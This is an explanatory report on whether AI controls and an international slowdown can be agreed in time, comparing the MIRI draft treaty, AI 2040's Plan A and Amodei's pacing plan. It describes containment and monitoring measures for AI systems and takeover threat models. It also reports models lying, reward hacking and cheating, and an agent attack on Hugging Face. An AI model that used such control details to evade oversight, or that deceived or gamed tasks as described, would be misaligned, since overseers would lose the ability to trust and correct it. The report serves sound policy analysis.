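# Can AI controls be built in time? Lead time and international agreement on a common baseline

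## What an AI control regime is and why time may limit it

A control regime for artificial intelligence is the set of technical safeguards, company rules, laws and inspections that keep advanced AI within agreed limits. Debate about such regimes mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the United States, and governments are still working out how to supervise them. Some parts of a regime are already in place, while others are only proposals.

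Every part of a control regime takes time to invent, test, write into rules and check, and AI systems grow more capable in the meantime. One question is therefore whether time limits the quality of the controls more than money, talent or computing power does. The other is whether companies and governments can agree on a common baseline before developers build systems that require it. A common baseline is a minimum set of controls that every leading developer and its government accept, though any of them may go further on its own.

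### The three layers of a regime

Technical safeguards, in and around the model itself, form the innermost layer. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes one called "bumpers", a method for alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers audit a model for signs that it has picked up other aims. When an audit finds something, they trace the cause, rewind the training to a point before the fault, change the procedure and train again, as many times as it takes. The author expects that developers could set up half a dozen or so checks that no model of the relevant ability could subvert all at once. The author also acknowledges that the method largely gives up on confident, principled arguments that a model is safe, and that repeating the same tests starts to select for models that merely pass them.

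Some controls apply to the company around the model, such as internal rules and audits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Under the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), they check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks on similar terms. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But a company can drop its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic scrapped a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone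 while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026).

Laws and treaties are the outer layer, and they exist partly because of cases like that one. One example is a licensing rule of the kind favoured by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company must submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next step is safe enough, to a regulator that builds no AI itself. Going ahead without approval is illegal. There is no such regulator between countries, so a treaty needs verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or records that each party keeps its commitments. Carlsmith points to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the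 International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents.

The outer layers depend on the inner one. A safety case is only as good as the tests behind it, and a treaty cannot usefully require a measurement that nobody has invented. Delays in the inner layer therefore tend to delay the outer ones.

### Lead time and competitive lead

Lead time is the time between starting to build a control and the arrival of the systems that need it. Competitive lead is how many months one company or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. A company can have a large competitive lead and almost no lead time if its own next model is dangerous enough to need the control.

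Writers do not always distinguish the two. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, uses "lead time" for the period of safety work that a given level of political will makes possible. The plans allow ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government alone secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company acts by itself and has only its competitive lead.

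Whoever is ahead can slow down and use the extra time for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But the leader has only as much time as its lead, which may not be much if everyone is racing. The same limit applies in an early formal model of AI races, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016 and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In the model, safety precautions slow a firm down, and the firm with the highest score wins. The strongest firm can therefore take precautions until they use up its lead over the second firm, but beyond that it risks losing. Each firm also improves its chances by cutting its own precautions, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

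Delaying a training run may add little lead time. On November 30, 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic was holding back a training run. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that delaying one run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the figure is slightly too low. Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland expects this to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the coming acceleration. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they rest on a sound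 distinction between delaying one training run and gaining the same amount of lead time.

Whether a leader will use any of its lead time for safety depends on what it expects its rival to do. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed, slower speed. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race or pace. Pacing generally means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. In the model, it means advancing no faster than the safety threshold rises, and pausing after exceeding it.

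Whether the firms pace themselves or race depends on how λ, the danger of racing, compares with two cutoffs. Let g be the speed of safety as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as the rival's capability grows. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot last, because either firm gains by breaking away. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in this middle range, where the leader is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly level with safety. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 (per unit of its starting profit) by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader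 therefore races, although both firms would do better if both paced.

There is some evidence about how people behave in the rival's position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where a safe move advanced them one step and an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps but increased the chance of a setback. Participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe move more often. This result was exploratory, reported after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move was a much firmer predictor, with participants choosing the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so.

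### Why time might be the binding resource

Rivalry leaves less time to build AI controls, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would also divert resources from safety research and promote secrecy. Still, many who want a slowdown regard time as the binding resource, meaning that more of the other resources would not help much without more time.

Time may limit AI controls because they have to be developed in sequence, and a rich company can't easily speed that up by hiring more researchers, renting more chips or paying for more audits. Testers need a model before they can learn how it fails. Engineers need to know about the failure before they can fix it, and legislators who want to require the fix need evidence that it works. Inspections come after the law, and rivals come to trust them only after seeing them work for a while. In Anthropic's *When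 AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark observe that the trust and infrastructure behind verification regimes such as that of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of politics to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Fudenberg and Koh go further and assume in their model that nothing firms spend makes safety advance any faster.

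That assumption may not hold, because AI systems may do much of the work themselves, and do it quickly. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in safety research: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size commercial models, and people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Still, the agents worked on a technical safeguard much faster than the human researchers did.

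It is unclear how much AI labour can speed up this work. In an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, adding automated researchers produces a slower acceleration when research steps must follow one another, or none if that constraint is strict enough. But automated researchers might also get better at choosing what to try, which would reduce the number of steps. Carlsmith welcomes AI labour but still thinks time matters, because even AI systems doing nearly all the alignment work would need some time to do it. Speeding up one step also often moves the delay to another, a pattern computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered this when AI-written code piled up faster than people could review it. Political schedules are harder to shorten, since greater intelligence can't bring an election forward. On this evidence, the claim that time is the limiting resource is much stronger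 for laws and treaties than for technical safeguards.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A team starts work on a control in month 0, using the best model of the day. The control takes 18 months to design and test, and a markedly stronger model comes out every 6 months. New models appear in months 6, 12 and 18, so when the control is ready, the model the team built it for is three generations behind the newest one.

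| Case | Months to build the control | Months between models | Newer models out when it is ready | Months until the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Development slows by half | 18 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Control built in 9 months | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Both changes | 9 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Either slowing development or building the control faster would make the control arrive one generation late instead of three. After 18 months, however, there would be one new model to worry about if development slowed, compared with three if only the control were built faster. The control would arrive before the next model only if both changes were made.

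Whether controls can keep up depends on the ratio of the time it takes to build them to the time between new models. If AI labour halves both, building takes 9 months and a new model arrives every 3 months, so building still spans three generations. Speeding up only part of the work also has a limited effect. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months go on design and testing, which AI makes ten times faster, and 6 go on rule-making, which AI doesn't speed up. The total falls to 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 months, which is two and a half times faster but still longer than the 6 months between models.

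Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete at least half the time has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow to about 23 times its starting value during the 18 months it might take to build AI controls.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The time between successive models may now shrink because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the full version had not arrived but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. By September Amodei judged that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation. He called for pacing, also citing that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Martin, a fellow at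 the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, but that no company seemed willing to slow down without some assurance about the others.

People who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about the remedy. One camp wants an enforced international halt or slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks that making superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) safe needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. Another camp, represented by Amodei, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and prefers that companies and democratic governments lead in setting the pace. Others would build controls now, country by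 country and company by company, rather than make safety wait for an international agreement. Some of the opposition to a slowdown reflects suspicion of the leading firms. Nolan notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety rules to hold back its rivals, which the company denies.

The camps disagree on four points. The first is how much extra time would help. Amodei thinks that even a year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland does not expect high confidence in so short a time. The second is how long it would take to negotiate and verify an agreement. The third is what a common baseline should contain and which companies and governments would resist it. The fourth is how long an agreement would last once a party saw something to gain by leaving it or secretly cheating.

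## The case for an enforced international halt or slowdown

People who want an enforced international halt or slowdown think that controls good enough for superintelligence would take many years to build, and that no company or country is far enough ahead of its rivals to wait that long. They conclude that only an agreement between governments could provide enough time, so the agreement would have to come before the controls.

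Two groups have worked this view out in detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China let AI advance slowly under joint supervision and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this proposal Plan A.

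### Why governments would have to create the time

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next contender would probably catch up within a couple of years. Whoever caught up would still have to go further to reach superintelligence, but both periods are far shorter than the decades that safety work might take.

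They expect such a long wait partly because of how developers make AI models. An automated process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Nobody can write a goal into the weights by hand or say with certainty why the model made a particular choice. Developers have also failed at problems that should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden material, and models sometimes lie to their users or "reward hack", completing a task through a shortcut the developer did not intend. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, months after the draft treaty appeared, fits the same pattern.

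The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. This is a serious difficulty for the bumpers method and any other approach in which developers discover faults only as they occur. Scher and colleagues do not think licensing would solve it either, because regulators know no more than companies do about how to align a superintelligence.

They do not claim to know how long the work would take. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. They would prefer a treaty that allows for decades, since leaders could always end it early. Governments would also want at least several years to address problems that would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy, such as mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

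AI systems might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues think this could work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem quickly, and cleverer ones would be more dangerous to build. Either way, people would need to trust the systems or find a way to get honest work from systems they don't trust. Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration with AI agents weakens the doubt about whether early systems are clever enough, but it is much less clear how such agents would do on problems where nobody can recognise a correct answer.

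A later start would also make a halt harder to enforce. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so governments that wait for clear danger may act only after a dangerous model exists. They would then have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which would take much more invasive inspections. While they waited, more chips would spread around the world, and some governments might build secret data centres.

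*AI 2040* raises an equal concern about who would control the AI. It forecasts that companies will build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and that the winner of the race is unlikely to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. Even if the winner aligned its AI, according to the AI Futures Project, a tiny group of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. A company's technical safeguards would not prevent that group from using its AI this way.

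### The MIRI draft treaty

Under the MIRI draft, governments would cap the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval.

The cap is below the amount of computation already used to train near-frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The cap would limit a new model to about a quarter of the first figure, or a fifth of the second. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Governments could change the numbers during negotiations or later.

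Governments would also have to know where the chips are, or developers could train in secret. The draft therefore bars anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under this limit, someone with an unmonitored cluster could break the lower limit on training but would have great difficulty breaking the upper one. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a real training run might manage half of that. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

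These limits would not hold for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which nobody would check, could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Eventually a consumer computer would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or around two years of average progress.

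Scher and colleagues propose that governments ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, along with research that would undermine the monitoring. Developers of narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that it is justified here because AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They also think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make a ban easier to police.

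The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, though they could admit other states with significant power over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the council can respond quickly. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification, but each country would also gather its own evidence because neither would trust the other's claims.

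The halt would have no fixed end date. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and agreed that their methods worked. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They judge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political will grows. Arms control agreements have developed in a similar way. But a slow start would give chips and algorithms time to improve, which is what Scher and colleagues most want to avoid. They expect the draft agreement to work if governments adopt it soon, but are less sure that it would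 work later.

They also acknowledge drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They accept that authoritarian governments could abuse the new powers to track researchers and computing, but argue that a race would concentrate power much more, because perhaps one to ten people would end up in control of a superintelligence.

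### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let AI keep improving, but much more slowly. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Larsen wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

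*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) presents its proposal as a scenario because its authors think that most AI policy proposals fall apart when somebody tries to describe, year by year, how they would succeed. It acknowledges a great deal of uncertainty about the best strategy and invites others to work out rival plans in the same detail.

The scenario's turning point comes in 2029, when the United States and China agree not to race. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, though he speaks only for himself. China would share American fears about losing control of AI, and because it would be behind in the race, it would benefit from an enforced tie.

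The two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing the existing ones and moving them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, and that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Companies also have to publish all their AI research, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and nobody can gain much by racing in secret.

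From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training more capable models and selling access to them, but only in monitored data centres and up to a ceiling. The two governments raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AI is roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans.

During this pause, huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. The companies do not have to assume the systems are trustworthy. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Human experts and AI systems playing the part of a misaligned model also try to break the security. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one is built.

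The pause need not hold back the economy. In the scenario, the AI systems do so much useful work that governments pay every citizen a dividend. Adjusted for falling prices, it grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are highly speculative, but the prospect of wealth matters to the plan because it would give voters and companies more reason to support a slowdown.

In the scenario, researchers are very confident by around 2040 that the AI systems are aligned, and governments give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. Development restarts soon afterwards and leads to superintelligence. Alexander notes in the Astral Codex Ten post that the restart is quick mainly for the sake of the story, and that he would wait until 2100 if aligned systems advised it.

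### How the two plans differ

| | MIRI draft treaty | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Training above a rising ceiling, then all progress beyond top human level |
| For how long | Until it is safe to resume, possibly decades | Slower progress from about 2029, with a full pause from the mid-2030s to about 2040 |
| Who may continue | Users of existing models, small-scale trainers, and developers of narrow AI | Existing companies and newcomers, in monitored data centres |
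| What ends the restraint | A years-long record of success in alignment, expert agreement, and controls on misuse | Strong confidence that AI at top human level is aligned |

The plans differ most over AI that is about as capable as the best human researchers. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds it, since it could automate AI research and lead quickly to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wants to build it, confine it to secure data centres and put it to work.

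If such systems cannot be controlled, Plan A stops too late. But if international agreements rarely last for decades, the MIRI halt may collapse before human researchers solve alignment without help from advanced AI. The evidence is inconclusive. Today's models do a lot of useful work despite their faults, which favours Plan A, but nobody has had to contain a system as capable as those in the scenario.

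The two camps are on good terms. The AI Futures Project lists a long shutdown, which it calls Plan S, among its alternatives. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, cites the MIRI draft as an example of Plan S and would accept either deal.

They also disagree about openness. A commenter on the launch post for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that researchers who publish freely will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controlling big data centres would not help. The commenter wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearance and make spreading it a serious crime. Another participant replied that the argument was overstated because Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress.

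One of the scenario's authors saw some benefit in restricting what researchers may tell one another, but worried that the public would then be less able to judge the risks. Secrecy also might not make the deal more stable, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. When the commenter argued for less computing power in the world as well, the author conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

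### Countries that stay outside

A treaty between the United States and China would not bind other countries, and one that refused to sign might carry on and win the race. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt has to cover the whole world, but they do not think it needs every country's signature, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the chip designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. All are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. If these companies sold only to licensed customers, a country outside the agreement might be unable to get the chips to train a frontier model, even if it had plenty of money and talented researchers.

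Both plans would also give other countries reasons to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In Plan A, countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but little real say in decisions. The MIRI coalition would respond to countries that still refused with export controls, then sanctions and visa bans, and finally whatever other means it had to disrupt their AI work.

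This is a good answer to the worry about small holdouts, but it does not work if either China or the United States stays out, because China designs and makes its own AI chips and the United States has even more control over the supply. Taiwan also complicates matters because Beijing claims the island, so joint control of its factories would touch on one of the most sensitive disputes between the two governments.

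Controlling new chips also does nothing about those already in other countries. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a country with one-eightieth of what it needs today would have enough in four years. A coalition could therefore act without every country joining for some years, but it could do so for decades only if it also slowed research everywhere. It is also hard to see how it would stop a nuclear-armed country outside it that was determined to go ahead.

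### The risk of a sudden collapse

A slowdown might hold for years and then fail suddenly, leaving the world in more danger than before. Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres while they hold AI below the ceiling. If the deal collapsed, they could turn all of that computing power to AI research at once. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. If racing were 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosive acceleration, a collapse could greatly increase that risk.

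Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the race continues, s the chance if the slowdown lasts, f the chance if it collapses, and c the probability that it collapses. The slowdown reduces the overall chance of catastrophe when (1 − c)s + cf is less than r, which means c must be less than (r − s)/(f − s). The values of s and f below are invented.

| Risk if the race continues (r) | Risk if the slowdown lasts (s) | Risk after a collapse (f) | Slowdown is safer if the chance of collapse is below |
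|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% | 17% |

People should therefore accept a very fragile agreement if they are almost certain that a race would be fatal, but ask for a much sturdier one if they put the risk at 10%.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can disable the other's computing power. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. A government that broke the deal would lose the computing power it had hoped to use. Plan A also keeps the wait short. According to the post on Astral Codex Ten, if governments did nothing with the agreement for fifty years, it would probably fall apart and leave everyone where they started. Even the 1.5% of chips that a country might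 hide could eventually give it a decisive advantage, though the project expects this to take more than a decade.

Governments could also limit the buildup of chips and algorithms that would fuel a new race if an agreement failed. In the discussion of the launch post, another commenter proposed a variant of Plan A that lets algorithms improve but severely restricts the supply of computing power, and thought that this alone could add 15 to 30 years in many cases. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter option, in which governments would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve the safe use of existing models. The MIRI draft therefore also leaves some chips that could be used in a new race, although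 its ban on research should mean that the race would start from weaker algorithms.

### Whether the plans assume the danger

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. According to Semafor, they dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity and see no reason to slow down because of it.

They are right that neither plan proves the danger. Scher and colleagues openly decline to defend their view of alignment in full and offer general intuitions instead. They also rely on surveys of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a lot of worried experts, but most respondents put the chance below 10%.

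The case for a halt does not require disaster to be inevitable. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Some opponents of a halt also think the risk is that large. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, and he disagrees with the MIRI authors mostly about the remedy. However, the dry-tinder problem is much more serious at a risk of around 10% than it would be if disaster were inevitable, so people who defend a halt with that number also need to show that it would last.

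Accelerationists also object that the world would lose the benefits of faster AI progress. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want the abundance. Plan A has a reasonable answer, provided that AI at top human level is as productive as the plan predicts. The objection is stronger against the MIRI halt, which would keep AI near its present level for as long as it lasted. Delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that advanced AI might help to prevent, as the post on Astral Codex Ten notes. Alexander takes this as a reason to limit the delay to decades, not to avoid it.

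### The missing political will

Governments have shown little sign of wanting either plan. In September, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that Trump and Xi might cooperate more narrowly on its most dangerous risks. Such limited cooperation would fit the first stages of the MIRI route much better than the 2029 deal in *AI 2040*.

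Even a president who wanted Plan A might not be able to deliver it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario's president quickly takes charge of the AI companies, reorganises the country's computing power and commits the United States to a decade-long regime. In reality, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and owners can sue the government. This is a strong objection to the scenario's timetable, and it also applies to the MIRI draft, which would need the same institutions to restrict research.

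In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project put international coordination before any serious domestic regulation, but it has since changed its mind. A month later, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

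Kokotajlo now takes the same view, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One measure on his list would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. The United States could pass such a law without China's consent, but it would gain no more time than its lead over China allows unless China did the same or slowed down because it lacked American models.

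Lifland wants the immediate pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, he would resume development only as fast as needed to stay ahead, and would look for ways to slow China down.

Supporters of a halt disagree about whether to prepare for that kind of failure. Some think that safety-minded companies should stop immediately and their employees should resign, whatever their rivals do. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, considers a global pause the best outcome but thinks it is a mistake to have no fallback. If governments cannot agree in time, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be in front and to pause together shortly before superintelligence. They could then work on alignment only until the next company caught up, which might take two or six months.

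## The case for pacing led by companies and democratic governments

People who want to slow AI development without stopping it would start with steps companies can take now, ask democratic governments to require them, and try to bring in China and other rivals. Amodei set out the fullest version of this plan in two essays published in September and November 2026.

The plan's main attraction is that it can start without a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want the halt they propose. A company, however, can let outside evaluators into its offices next month. But it can also ask them to leave, and it cannot make its rivals admit evaluators. Much of the debate about pacing therefore concerns how much voluntary steps can achieve before governments have to take over.

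### The warnings of June 2026

The plan grew out of *When AI builds itself*, a report by the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. In it, Favaro and Clark proposed a way for leading developers and governments to slow frontier AI together or pause it for a time (Quartz, 2026). They did not claim that recursive self-improvement was inevitable, according to EM360Tech, but they saw signs of it in their own company. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and AI models were writing 80% of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

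Anthropic was asking for more than it had before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei explained that safety advocates had mostly sought policies that kept options open, because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take.

According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Favaro and Clark gave few details of how the brake would work, but they accepted that all the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and said that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

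OpenAI raised the same subject that week. According to Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026), it asked Congress for a federal framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would evaluate the most capable models. It also supported tracking progress towards recursive self-improvement. The framework would also turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism" (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

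The companies could not simply agree among themselves to slow down. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. So even a slowdown in which companies go first would need some help from the government.

### What the July statement asks for

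In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. By September, 1,386 employees had signed, including Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Google DeepMind and Meta AI.

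The signatories made a modest request for the option to gain time if they turned out to need it. They did not ask the government to slow anything down yet, and they did not propose a limit or a date.

Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the political situation in mind. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models, with few clear rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models.

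The vagueness also let people with different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to survive a deadly race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, hoped the labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

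### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed one such mechanism in September. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. But he thought researchers could now use extra time well, because they had models that could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks.

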